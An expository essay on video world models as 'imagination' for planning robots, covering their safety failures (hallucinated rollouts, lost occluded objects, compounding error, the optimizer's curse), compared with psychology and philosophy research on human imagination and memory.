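# Video world models as imagination for planning agents, and their safety risks

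## How an agent uses a video model to imagine the future

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, given its present state and an action. A video world model makes its predictions as images. Given the last few frames from a robot's camera and a command such as "move the gripper five centimetres left", it generates the frames that the camera would probably record next. Robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs use these predictions to compare actions before taking one, to practise where mistakes do no damage, and to test behaviour that would be dangerous to test for real. Researchers call this "imagination" because people do something similar when they picture crossing a road before stepping off the kerb. The agent still has to act in the real world, where relying on a wrong prediction can cause a collision.

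### The terms

Most of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as where the objects are, how fast they are moving, and whether a cup is full. The agent receives an *observation*, such as a camera frame, which usually shows only part of the state. It then takes an *action*, such as a motor command, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step (perhaps +1 for a cup on the shelf and −10 for a cup on the floor). The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on its observations. A good policy yields a large total reward on average.

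In these terms a world model is an estimate of

p(next state, reward | state, action),

which reads as the probability of each possible next state and reward, given the present state and the action. It has to be a probability because the same push sometimes topples a cup and sometimes only slides it.

In the survey *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) count a network as a world model only if it predicts how the future would differ if the robot did something else. Continuing a clip plausibly is not enough, however good the pictures are. Such a prediction is usually called *action-conditioned*. Hou and colleagues use "action" broadly, to include instructions like "put the cup in the sink" as well as motor commands.

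A robot rarely has access to the true state. It has past frames and commands, which a network must compress into an internal summary that stands in for the state. Errors can arise at this step, before the model predicts anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. For example, a summary good enough for fetching a cup could leave out a person's hand resting next to it.

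### One step of prediction

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a fairly typical world model. It has 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and largely follows the design of Dreamer 4, an agent that learns inside its own world model. Hansen and Wang trained the model on video of 200 simulated tasks, including arcade games, walking figures and robot arms.

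The first part is the *encoder*. It takes a colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers, cuts it into 256 square patches and compresses the frame about 37 to 1, into a grid of 64 by 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The encoder learns which details to keep without anyone specifying them. During training, the researchers blank out a random share of the patches, up to 90% of a frame, and the encoder and decoder together learn to fill them in. The encoder therefore keeps whatever helps to redraw the kind of picture that was common in the training data.

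The *dynamics network* comes next and is the largest part, with 250 million parameters. It takes the codes of the frames so far and the actions, and outputs the code of the next frame. It starts with random noise in place of the next code and removes the noise in a few passes, as few as four, until the result fits the past and the action. Different starting noise can give a different next frame, which is how this type of network samples from the probability distribution in the formula above.

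The *decoder* then turns the predicted code back into a picture, mostly for people to look at. The next prediction does not need the picture, because the predicted code is added to the history and fed back into the dynamics network with the next action. Repeating this step produces a *rollout*, a predicted sequence of future states or frames. At 15 frames per second, the rate of Hansen and Wang's data, a 32-step rollout covers about two seconds. From the second step onwards, the network works partly from its own output, without new camera images to correct it.

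In this field, a *hallucination* is a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what the real environment would do. Hansen and Wang link one kind to each stage. The encoder and decoder may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the player and goal in the right places but the walls of another maze from the training data. The dynamics network may predict much the same future whatever action the agent takes. Over a long rollout, the model may predict events that the game does not allow, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. Early faults are especially troublesome because if the code contains the wrong walls, even a perfect dynamics network will predict a route through the wrong maze.

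### Three uses, and how an error gets out

*Planning in imagination* happens when the agent is deciding what to do. The agent considers several action sequences, the model produces a rollout for each, and the agent starts on the sequence whose rollout scores best. A model error can cause harm within seconds if it changes the scores enough that the agent picks and carries out the wrong sequence. The next camera frame arrives soon afterwards and may allow a correction, provided that it shows what the model got wrong.

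Sometimes the new frame leads to a worse prediction. *NavWAM* (2026) presents a navigation model that predicts a view together with a short sequence of actions. It describes a real robot that turned too far left, probably because of wheel friction. The model predicted an inconsistent future from this unexpected viewpoint. The actions followed that prediction, and the robot drifted off course and collided.

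*Training in imagination* means improving a policy on a world model's rollouts instead of on real experience. The finished policy may never use the world model again, but it keeps what it learned there. Suppose that cups in the model never tip over, however hard the gripper knocks them. Rough grasping is then quicker and has no downside, so the policy will learn to grasp roughly and will do the same in a real kitchen. If it breaks a cup there, tracing the accident back to the faulty rollouts will take some work, because the world model is no longer running and the rollouts may be months old.

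In *evaluation*, the third use, developers run a policy inside the model to see how the policy behaves, and perhaps to decide whether to release it. The model issues no actions, but a wrong prediction becomes a wrong test result. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows how this could happen in driving. The usual driving datasets consist almost entirely of trips that ended safely, because crashes are rare and safety drivers intervene before most conflicts become crashes. The paper reports that two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, often generated a future without a collision when given dashcam footage from shortly before a real one. A reckless driving policy could pass a test inside such a model, and a planner that relied on it could rate a dangerous trajectory as highly as a cautious one.

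Wang and colleagues add that an imagined test is more useful when the video model is independent of the policy being tested. That seems right, but independence is not easy to arrange, because a policy and a model that learned from the same recordings will tend to have the same gaps.

Planning and training also share a problem called *model exploitation*. Both search for the behaviour that scores highest in the model, and they can select a behaviour because the model predicts better consequences than it would really have. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its safety, because the search tends to pick out predictions that are too favourable.

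### From 1990 to interactive video

The basic design is older than deep learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) describes an agent made of two networks. A model network learned to predict all of the agent's inputs, including special "pain" and "pleasure" inputs that carried the reward. A controller network chose the actions, and it learned by using the model to calculate how a small change in its behaviour would alter the predicted pain.

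Schmidhuber already warned that the model might be inaccurate, that it might overwrite old knowledge when the controller moved into new situations, or that the controller might keep repeating one action, so that the model never learned what the alternatives would do. In his group's test of balancing a pole on a cart without information about speeds, the researchers got the best results when they replaced the learned model with exact equations.

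In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, from about the same time, Thrun, Moller and Linden chained copies of a learned model together to look several steps ahead. They adjusted the plan to improve the predicted reward, executed only the first action, and then repeated the procedure. With a look-ahead of four steps, a simulated robot arm intercepted a rolling ball instead of trailing behind it. They also suggested planning fewer steps ahead whenever the model's current error was larger than the effect of the plan's first action on the predictions, which is still sensible advice.

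Those networks handled only a handful of numbers per step, and models of images came later. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for the video game Doom inside its own model of the game. The same year, *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) presented PlaNet, which planned from camera images by searching in a compressed state. On six simulated control tasks, it came close to strong methods that use no model, and sometimes beat them, with about 200 times fewer practice episodes. The Dreamer agents that followed kept the compressed state but used the imagined rollouts to train a policy. Instead of images, DeepMind's MuZero predicts only what a search over moves requires, namely rewards, promising moves and how good a position is. It reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules.

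Video generation then improved, and OpenAI presented its video generator Sora as a kind of world simulator. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) recounts the argument that followed about whether such a system is a world model at all. The definition by actions explains the disagreement, because a generator that turns a caption into a clip gives an agent no way to predict what would happen if it turned left instead.

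Interactive video models generate worlds that respond to a player's actions. Google DeepMind's Genie, from February 2024, learned to do this from unlabelled game footage, producing two-dimensional worlds at about one frame per second. By August 2025, Genie 3 generated three-dimensional scenes at 24 frames per second, and Genie 4 followed in October 2026.

### A planning loop with numbers

PlaNet and many later systems plan by combining two older methods. The *cross-entropy method* searches for a good plan by trying random candidates, keeping the best few, and drawing the next candidates from around those. Under *model-predictive control*, the agent plans several steps ahead but executes only the first action or first few before observing again and making a new plan.

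In an example with made-up figures, a wheeled robot is in a straight aisle with a charging dock 2 metres ahead. The robot makes one move per second and plans two moves at a time. After each move, the reward is minus the remaining distance to the dock, so a reward nearer to zero is better. The planner starts with no preference, so it draws each move from a bell curve with average 0 and spread 1 metre. It draws six candidate plans, and the world model predicts where each would take the robot.

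| Plan | Moves (m) | Predicted positions (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5, then 0.8 | −0.5, 0.3 | −4.2 |
| B | 0.3, then −0.4 | 0.3, −0.1 | −3.8 |
| C | 1.0, then 0.6 | 1.0, 1.6 | −1.4 |
| D | 0.6, then 1.0 | 0.6, 1.6 | −1.8 |
| E | −1.2, then 0.1 | −1.2, −1.1 | −6.3 |
| F | 0.1, then 0.5 | 0.1, 0.6 | −3.3 |

Plan C, for example, scores −1.4 because it leaves 1.0 metre after the first move and 0.4 after the second. The planner keeps only the two best plans, C and D. Their first and second moves both average 0.8 metres, with a spread of 0.2. The new bell curves use this average and spread.

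The second round therefore draws six plans that all head for the dock. If the best two are 1.1 metres then 0.8 (score −1.0) and 0.9 then 1.0 (score −1.2), their average is 1.0 then 0.9. The planner stops there, and the robot executes only the first move, 1.0 metre forward.

In reality, the wheels slip and the robot ends up at 0.8. If it had continued with the old plan, it would have stopped at 1.7, well short of the dock. Instead, it takes a new picture, searches again from 0.8, and chooses a move of about 1.2. Replanning can correct for an error the model did not predict because the camera shows where the robot really is.

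Real planners run the same loop on a larger scale. PlaNet plans 12 steps ahead. In each of ten rounds, it draws 1,000 candidates and keeps the best 100, for a total of 10,000 rollouts per decision. The amount of computation per prediction therefore matters, and it is a large part of the difference between models that predict frames and models that predict only compressed states.

PlaNet draws no pictures while it plans. It needs its decoder in training, where the task of redrawing the frame gives the network a rich signal to learn from, but the planner reads predicted rewards straight off the compressed state. V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot model from Meta that *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduces, predicts features of the next frame and never has to render it. A person supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for the action whose predicted features come closest to those of the picture. ("Compressed"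 is a loose word in this case. The features of one frame come to about 360,000 numbers, more than the pixels do. What the model escapes is the duty to get every pixel right.)

The same paper compares V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, with both running on one graphics card and looking one step ahead. Over ten rounds, Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with 800 per round. That is roughly 0.3 seconds per prediction for Cosmos and 0.002 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC.

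Researchers still dispute whether predicting pixels is worth the computation, and speed is not the only consideration. Pixels and compressed states each have safety drawbacks. An engineer can watch a predicted video and notice that a pedestrian has disappeared, although realistic pictures can also hide bad physics. Nobody can inspect a compressed state this way. Wang and colleagues see a particular risk in models like MuZero, which are trained to predict only what the task needs and may leave out facts that matter for safety.

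### A worker behind a curtain

The robot from the earlier example now has a plastic strip curtain across its aisle, 1.2 metres from where it starts. The robot is free to drive through the curtain. A worker walks behind the curtain and stops 1.5 metres from the robot's starting point, where the camera cannot see her. Hitting anything now adds −10 to the reward. Wang and colleagues use a similar case, in which a robot approaches a hidden obstacle, to show how a small fault in a model can affect the way the robot moves.

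If the model still represents the worker, plans C and D both run into her, and their scores fall to −11.4 and −11.8. F and B become the best two plans. The average first move drops from 0.8 metres to 0.2, and in later rounds the planner searches among plans that stop short of the curtain or just behind it. If the model no longer represents the worker, the scores stay as they are in the table and the robot sets off at full speed. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" when it changes a relation such as which plan ranks first or which plans are feasible. Getting the curtain's colour wrong might be a far larger error in pixels, but it would not change any of these relations.

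Current models do lose things in this way. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes objects vanishing behind a screen and coming out in impossible places as a characteristic failure of generated video. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) interrupted the view of ongoing events such as pouring water, and every video model they scored continued the event correctly less than 10% of the time.

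The most precise measurement is of the predictor in V-JEPA 2, the model V-JEPA 2-AC builds on. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) hid a moving ball in simple rendered scenes and checked whether the prediction for the hidden region looked more like a scene with the ball or one without it. For one mid-sized version, the prediction was closer to "ball present" in 92% of scenes at the moment the ball disappeared, but in none about a quarter of a second later. The figure was somewhat higher for a ball that had stopped before it disappeared, at 41% on average. When a rigid box closed over the ball, the encoder's output still revealed the contents three and a half seconds later, but the predictor made almost no use of that information.

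Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, so we can only guess how it would behave in an aisle with a curtain. They found that brief extra training on scenes with containers largely corrected the fault for containers, which suggests that the fault comes from how people train these models and is not a fixed limit.

Replanning does not help the robot in the aisle this time. It makes its first move, slips, and stops at 0.8 metres. As before, it uses the new picture to correct its position, but the picture shows only the curtain. The robot searches again, finds a clear path, and picks a move of 1.2 metres. It reaches the curtain at a little over one metre per second. The strips part and the worker comes into view 0.3 metres ahead, so the robot has about a quarter of a second to stop.

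## What studies of human imagination show about constructed futures

A person walking down the robot's aisle would probably slow at the plastic curtain, because she can picture a colleague behind it even if she has never seen anyone there. In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed that people build such scenes from pieces of earlier experience, perhaps the aisle, a colleague's face and a collision in a doorway last year. They called this the *constructive episodic simulation hypothesis* (constructive simulation, for short).

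Episodic memory is memory for particular events in one's own life. Schacter (2012), in *Adaptive constructive processes and the future of memory*, treats it as a supply of details that people can recombine to imagine several futures without acting on any of them. But people sometimes place a detail in the wrong event or mistake an imagined event for a real one. On this view, such errors are a by-product of the flexibility that makes planning possible.

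The evidence does not show that memory evolved for planning. Schacter uses "adaptive" to mean useful and makes no claim about evolution. In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2024) reviewed the proposed functions of episodic memory, which range from finding hidden food to keeping track of allies. They concluded that nobody has firmly established any of them, and that episodic memory might be a by-product of the ability to imagine the future.

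### Amnesia and the ability to imagine

If imagining draws on episodic memory, people who have lost that memory should find it hard to imagine anything new. Demis Hassabis, who later co-founded DeepMind, tested this with Kumaran and two other colleagues in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007). They compared five people with amnesia and ten healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had damage to the hippocampus, a structure long known to matter for memory, on both sides of the brain. The researchers asked everyone to imagine and describe ten scenes, such as a beach, a pub or a possible event next weekend, and to make up something new each time.

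The patients' scenes averaged 27.5 on a richness scale from 0 to 60, while the healthy group's averaged 45.1. The patients mentioned fewer objects and sensations, and their scenes were also less spatially coherent, averaging 0.10 on an index of spatial coherence compared with 3.68 for the healthy group. Lack of material does not seem to explain this, because one patient's scenes did not improve when the researchers gave him pictures, sounds and smells to work with.

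The patients did not seem to notice much wrong. They rated their sense of "being there" at 3.5 out of 5, almost the same as the healthy group's 3.7, and found the task no harder. Yet when the researchers showed them a list of possible descriptions, they picked ones like "it was a collection of separate images". A specific question brought out a fault that a general question about vividness had missed. (With only five patients, the lack of a difference in the ratings is weak evidence, and someone with amnesia may have few rich scenes to compare with.)

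Hassabis and his colleague Eleanor Maguire built a rival theory on this result. According to *scene construction theory*, the hippocampus supplies a coherent space for placing details, which remembering, imagining and navigating all require. In *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, Mullally and Maguire (2014) argue that one advantage of the theory over constructive simulation is that it explains why these patients also get lost. They add that the patients could vividly imagine a single object without a setting.

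*Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (2014) adds further support. In this study, the same two researchers asked patients how events might have gone differently. The patients could take an episode apart, add and recombine elements, and find plausible alternatives about as well as healthy people could. They could therefore still recombine elements despite damage that breaks up imagined scenes. But the tasks did not draw on the patients' own pasts, so Schacter and Addis can reply that their theory is about a different kind of material.

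Some patients fit neither theory neatly. One of the original five, P01, had lost half his hippocampal volume and was severely amnesic, but he imagined scenes normally. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) looked for a similar case and found Jon, whose amnesia dates from early in life. In both men the remaining hippocampal tissue was still active. Mullally and Maguire suggest that this activity was enough for P01 to build scenes, and that people with early damage may piece scenes together from general knowledge. Both explanations are reasonable, but researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

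General knowledge matters for imagining the future. *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) describes patients with semantic dementia, who lose their grasp of concepts but keep fairly good memories of recent events. The futures they imagine are fragmented and implausible. Someone planning a birthday party, for example, needs the general idea of a party as well as memories of particular cakes and friends.

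Brain scans show that remembering and imagining engage many of the same regions, including the hippocampus and parts of the frontal lobe. Early studies compared remembered past events with imagined future ones, so they couldn't show whether differences in brain activity came from an event being invented or from its being in the future. Pendleton and Clayton describe how Addis and colleagues separated the two by asking people to recombine details of their own lives into new events, some set in the past and some in the future. The front of the hippocampus was more active for invented events, whether past or future. The back of the hippocampus and visual areas were more active for real memories.

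Addis revised the theory in 2018 and now regards remembering and imagining as one process working on different mixtures of material. She cites overlapping brain activity as support, but also argues that differences in activity need not mean different processes, since the material may differ. She may well be right, but this means brain scans alone are unlikely to settle whether remembering and imagining are one process.

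### How false memories form

People with undamaged brains also make memory errors. In a standard experiment, a researcher presents a list such as *baker, butter, dough, flour, grain, knife, wheat*, and many participants later recall the word *bread*, which was not on it. When Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived this test in 1995, their participants recalled the missing word 40% of the time in one experiment and 55% in another. Many people say they remember studying the missing word.

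Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018), in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, explain why the mechanism is still worth having. In their example, a woman notices that her shopping list is for a cake, then leaves the list at work. She may wrongly recall that sugar was on it. But because she remembers the gist, she still knows roughly what to buy after she has forgotten the exact words.

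Imagining an event can also make people more confident that it happened, an effect called *imagination inflation*. In the first experiment, in 1996, participants rated how likely it was that each of 40 childhood events had happened to them. Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight events that they had rated as unlikely. The researchers then pretended to have lost the forms and asked for the ratings again. The University of Washington's *Experiments show that simply imagining fictitious childhood events sometimes makes people believe they experienced them* (1997) reports that 24% of those who had imagined breaking a window became more confident that they had done it, compared with 12% of those who had not imagined it. Across all eight events, the figures were 34% and 25%. The comparison is needed because ratings chosen for being low tend to rise a little anyway.

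Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, repeated the test with 279 people, using methods fixed in advance. On an eight-point scale, confidence rose by 0.74 points for events participants had imagined and 0.18 for events they had not. The effect is real but modest, and a higher rating falls well short of a full false memory. The effect was smaller when participants had two aids for telling imagined events from real ones, but only if the researchers had not undermined their trust in their own memory.

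Addis reports a result that bears more directly on constructive simulation. After people imagined past events assembled from details of several real ones, they were more likely to accept a detail from one memory as part of another. Recombining details would produce this error if it left some of them attached to the wrong memory.

### Does a true memory need a trace?

Philosophers disagree about what these findings imply about memory. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out the *causal theory* in 1966, on which remembering an event requires an unbroken causal link to one's experience of it, in the form of a trace stored in the brain. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, instead defends a *simulation theory*, on which remembering is imagining an event from one's own past through a reliable process. A trace often contributes to this process but isn't required.

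Michaelian's best argument starts with someone who is right by luck. She invents a childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping centre, and it turns out that she really did get lost in one. Her memory is accurate, but no trace of the event produced it. The same is true of someone who has forgotten an event and repeats what her diary says about it. Sorting memories only by accuracy and the presence of a trace puts these two cases in the same category. Michaelian separates them by asking whether the process that produced the memory was reliable and whether it took place within the person.

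McCarroll (2020), in *Remembering the Personal Past*, objects that this makes forgetting hard to explain. If a photograph or a relative's story can supply what a person needs to simulate an event, she could in principle always "remember" it, even if she retained nothing of the original experience. Forgetting is easy to explain if remembering depends on a memory trace, because traces fade.

Whichever side of this dispute is right, a prediction can be useful without a trace of the event it predicts, because future events have not left any yet. A planning agent needs a reliable process, and a single correct rollout is poor evidence of one. Inferring the present state is different, because the robot cannot tell that a worker is behind the curtain without information that comes from her. A reliable reconstruction of a typical aisle would leave that space empty.

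### How imagined futures mislead decisions

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2007) studied how people predict what will make them happy. Schacter summarises four faults they found in the scenes people imagine when making these predictions. For example, a woman deciding whether to move to a city by the sea pictures the beach, the most striking part of life there but not the most typical. She leaves out small things that will affect her mood, like the parking. She imagines the first weeks more than the fifth year, and she forgets that by the fifth year she will have a different job and different worries.

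Some of these errors start in memory. Schacter cites evidence that people base predictions on unusual past experiences because those come to mind most easily. He also cites work on the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. If someone remembers last year's tax return as an hour's work when it took all afternoon, she will probably set aside only an hour this year.

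In the best-known test of the planning fallacy, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. They also estimated how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and the average of those estimates was 49 days, still a week less than they actually took.

Imagining a future can also make it seem more probable. Before the 1976 American election, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning were more likely to predict that he would, and those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning leaned towards predicting a Ford victory. Schacter and Karl Szpunar later found that repeatedly imagining an everyday event made it seem more plausible, but only if the event was emotional. *Memories of the Future* (Szpunar, Addis and colleagues, 2013) adds that people forget the details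 of unpleasant imagined futures faster than those of pleasant or neutral ones, so after a day they remember their imagined futures as rosier than they were.

Participants in these experiments usually imagined one event that the experimenter chose. They did not search thousands of futures for the one that looked best, as the planning agent PlaNet does. The studies therefore show that imagined futures are biased but provide little evidence about model exploitation.

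### Do people run a physics engine?

Predicting whether a stack of plates will fall is closer to a robot's work than predicting happiness is. In *Simulation as an Engine of Physical Scene Understanding* (2013), Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people do it with something like the physics engine in a video game, which updates objects' positions in small time steps using approximate mechanical rules. In their account, a person knows only roughly where each object is, so she runs the engine a few times from slightly different starting positions and judges how likely the stack is to fall by how often it falls in those runs.

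People in the study looked at towers of ten blocks and judged how likely each was to fall. Their average judgements correlated at 0.92 with the proposed model's answers, but at only 0.64 with what the towers would really do. The model was therefore good at predicting people's mistakes. For example, people expect some precarious-looking towers to fall that would really stand. An exact simulation gets these right, but if the blocks start a few millimetres out of place, the tower nearly always collapses.

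Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found an error that this account should rule out. Suppose that a person estimates the chance of an event A by counting the runs in which it happens. Every run in which both A and B happen is also a run in which A happens, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

and her estimates should respect this however bad her physics is. In *Broken Physics*, participants watched the beginnings of physical events and judged how likely various outcomes were. They consistently rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. The result held in a first experiment with 60 people and in two further ones, with 180 and 100.

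One reply is that people simulate only part of the scene. Ilona Bass, Kevin Smith, Elizabeth Bonawitz and Tomer Ullman argue that people asked about one ball may leave a second ball out of their simulation, but include it when asked about both. The two answers then come from different simulations and need not agree. Halely Balaban and Ullman have since found that people can move only about one object at a time in imagination, which makes such partial simulation likely.

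Partial simulation seems the most promising of these ideas, but unless its defenders can say beforehand which objects a person will leave out, they can use it to explain almost any wrong answer. The idea also makes human imagination a less reassuring standard for machines. Someone who drops an object because the question did not mention it makes much the same mistake as the robot's model did when it lost the worker.

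### When imagining can give knowledge

People can still learn from imagining despite these errors. The philosopher Amy Kind argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016) that this is possible when the imaginer gives up some freedom. The imaginer has to start from the world as it is and, after imagining a change, follow its consequences, whatever they are. For example, someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door must keep both at their real sizes, and when she imagines turning the sofa, all of it has to turn.

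Kind's constraints correspond quite well to the parts of a world model. The encoder has to represent the present accurately, and the dynamics network has to predict accurately how it changes. But a person can sincerely try to respect both constraints and still get the sofa's width wrong. The constraints explain why some imagining yields knowledge, but they do not give the imaginer a way to check whether hers does.

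In *Learning Through Simulation* (2020), Sara Aronowitz and Tania Lombrozo discuss several examples, including experiments by Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black. People were asked about two glasses, one wide and one narrow, filled with water to the same height. Most people get it wrong when they reason about which glass must be tilted further before the water pours out. If they close their eyes, hold a glass and tilt it until they imagine the water reaching the rim, they correctly tilt the narrow one further.

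Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that this is neither observation nor ordinary inference. The person learns the answer without being able to say what it rests on, and by repeating the simulation she may work out some of the reasons and improve her understanding. Their account fits the glasses example well because years of drinking and pouring have trained the simulator. Without such experience, repetition could do harm, as it seems to when people imagine an event until they find it plausible.

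### People and video models compared

*A Generative Model of Memory Construction and Consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) presents a computer model of memory that is the closest link between the two fields. One network represents the hippocampus and memorises each experience after a single exposure. It then replays these memories to a second network, which represents the outer layers of the brain and learns to compress each experience into a short code and reconstruct it. This second network resembles the encoder and decoder of a video world model. Once trained, it can also generate new experiences from new codes.

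The errors made by Spens and Burgess's model look like those of human memory. When it was trained on handwritten digits, it recalled each one as closer to a typical example of that digit. It also falsely recalled words related to those it had studied. These results show that training a network to reconstruct experience is enough to produce such errors, though the brain might produce them in another way. Neuroscientists had already begun to describe the hippocampus as a generator, as in *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022). Much of the evidence in that paper comes from recordings of neurons in rodents, and it does not show that the brain computes as a video model does.

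Recombination and gap-filling are the best-supported parts of the comparison. The person who remembers *bread* and the encoder that gives an unfamiliar maze the walls of a familiar one both replace a missing detail with something typical. The patients' incoherent scenes resemble generated videos in which objects vanish or reappear in impossible places, but no one has shown that the two faults have a common cause.

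In Spens and Burgess's model, the hippocampal network need not keep what the generator can predict, so it can concentrate on what was surprising. A worker behind a curtain is one such detail. Engineers may find this idea useful, but whether a separate store of surprises would make planning safer is an open question that cannot be answered from the memory research.

People have several ways of telling what they imagined from what they saw. Memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail, while imagined events often come with a memory of the effort of making them up. Szpunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which the memory of effort was the more informative cue. This should be easier for machines, because software can label every frame as recorded or generated, but the label helps only if some part of the system uses it. During a rollout, the dynamics network builds on its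 own predictions in the same way as on recorded frames. Without labels, a policy that learns from a mixture of real and imagined experience can't use this cue either. This is loosely like imagination inflation, although the mechanisms are probably quite different.

Neither people nor video models are good at detecting when their predictions are guesses. The amnesic patients felt as present in their fragmented scenes as healthy people did in coherent ones, and the students' worst-case estimates were too short. A video model's picture of an unfamiliar place can be as sharp as its picture of a familiar one. Engineers can run the model several times with different starting noise and measure how much the futures differ, but this mainly shows how much randomness the model has learned to predict. It can miss *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from the model's own lack of knowledge, because the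 rollouts will agree if they all leave out the worker.

People also imagine far fewer futures than PlaNet does. Battaglia and colleagues could explain people's judgements with a handful of simulations per judgement, whereas PlaNet runs thousands for every decision. A person may choose a bad plan because she imagined it too favourably, but she has far fewer chances to come across a plan that seems to succeed only because she imagined it wrongly.

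Acting can correct either kind of imagination. This idea is central to Jianqiu Zhang's *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model* (2024), a philosophical comparison based on Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind must actively combine scattered perceptions into one coherent world. Zhang says that a complete imagination should also predict the next scene, compare the prediction with sensory input, and adjust itself. She describes Sora as working in a "dreaming mode", composing scenes from past experience and a text prompt. In her view, Sora lacks both a law of how things change and basic categories such as cause and effect, and more training would not supply them.

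The distinction between dreaming and tracking reality is helpful, and it applies to any rollout once the camera input stops. The claim about more training is much less secure, because Zhang infers it from how the systems work, and only tests of what larger models get right could settle it. But her comparison step is useful because many planning systems only half do it. When the robot's wheels slipped, the new image corrected its estimated position but did not change the model, which could make the same mistake the next day. People do learn from experience, but not dependably, because someone whose tax return took all afternoon still has to remember that when planning the next one.

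## Mathematical results on planning with an imperfect model

The effect of a model's errors depends on how the agent uses the predictions. Errors can build up over a rollout. A search can favor plans whose scores are too high. A model can also rank two plans in the wrong order, so that the agent carries out the worse one. These problems often occur together, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

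### Errors build up over a rollout

Suppose that at each step a model has an independent 1% chance of making a serious error, such as losing a worker behind a curtain. Its chance of getting through 32 steps without an error is 0.99^32, or about 0.72, so about 28% of 32-step rollouts contain at least one serious error. The figure is 11% for 12 steps, which is as far ahead as PlaNet plans, and 63% for 100 steps.

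Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because they cluster in unfamiliar situations. Suppose instead that one scene in ten is unfamiliar, and that the model has a 10% chance of an error at each step there and never makes one elsewhere. The average error rate is still 1% per step. Only about 10% of 32-step rollouts contain an error, but 97% of those that start in an unfamiliar scene do.

Small errors can also grow. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for an environment without randomness. Let e be the largest error that the model makes in one step, and let L be the most by which the real environment can multiply the gap between two states in one step. After k steps, the error is at most

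e × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

If the model is off by up to 1 centimetre per step and L is 1, the error after 32 steps is at most 32 centimetres. If L is 0.9, as it might be for a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, the limit is just under 10 centimetres. If L is 1.1, as it might be for a pole starting to topple, the limit is about 2 metres. Whether model errors grow exponentially therefore depends on the environment. The bound also requires the one-step error to stay below e in every state that the rollout visits. A rollout that drifts may enter states unlike anything in the training data, where nobody has measured the error.

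Collisions are difficult for this kind of bound because a small difference in position can determine whether one happens. If a worker is standing at 1.5 metres, a robot that stops at 1.49 metres misses her, but one that reaches 1.51 metres hits her. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) accordingly describes long rollouts as especially fragile in scenes with much physical contact. It reviews several remedies, including regularly returning to real observations, and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

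Video generators have a further difficulty when they produce a long video piece by piece, using a limited number of earlier frames for each piece. *Error Analyses of Auto-Regressive Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that later pieces usually contained larger errors. It also proves that such a generator unavoidably loses anything shown only in frames it no longer uses. If the worker appears only in those frames, better training cannot recover that information. Giving the generator more past frames helps it remember, but in tests on Minecraft and another game-like environment, methods that forgot less tended to accumulate more error.

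### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Errors can mislead a planner even if they average out to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest. Suppose a model scores 100 equally good plans, each with an independent random error drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero. The plan with the highest score will look, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. The gap is 0.85 with three plans, 1.54 with ten, and about 3.2 with 1,000, which is as many as PlaNet draws in one round.

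Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers plans of unequal value. The proof compares the planner's chosen plan with the truly best plan. The chosen plan's score is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher. The difference between score and true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen plan as for the best plan. For the best plan, this difference is zero on average, so the chosen plan's score is on average equal to or higher than its true value.

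A disappointing plan may still have been the right choice. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Someone who picks the highest estimate gets the best option 73% of the time, but should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations. (The original article gave 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

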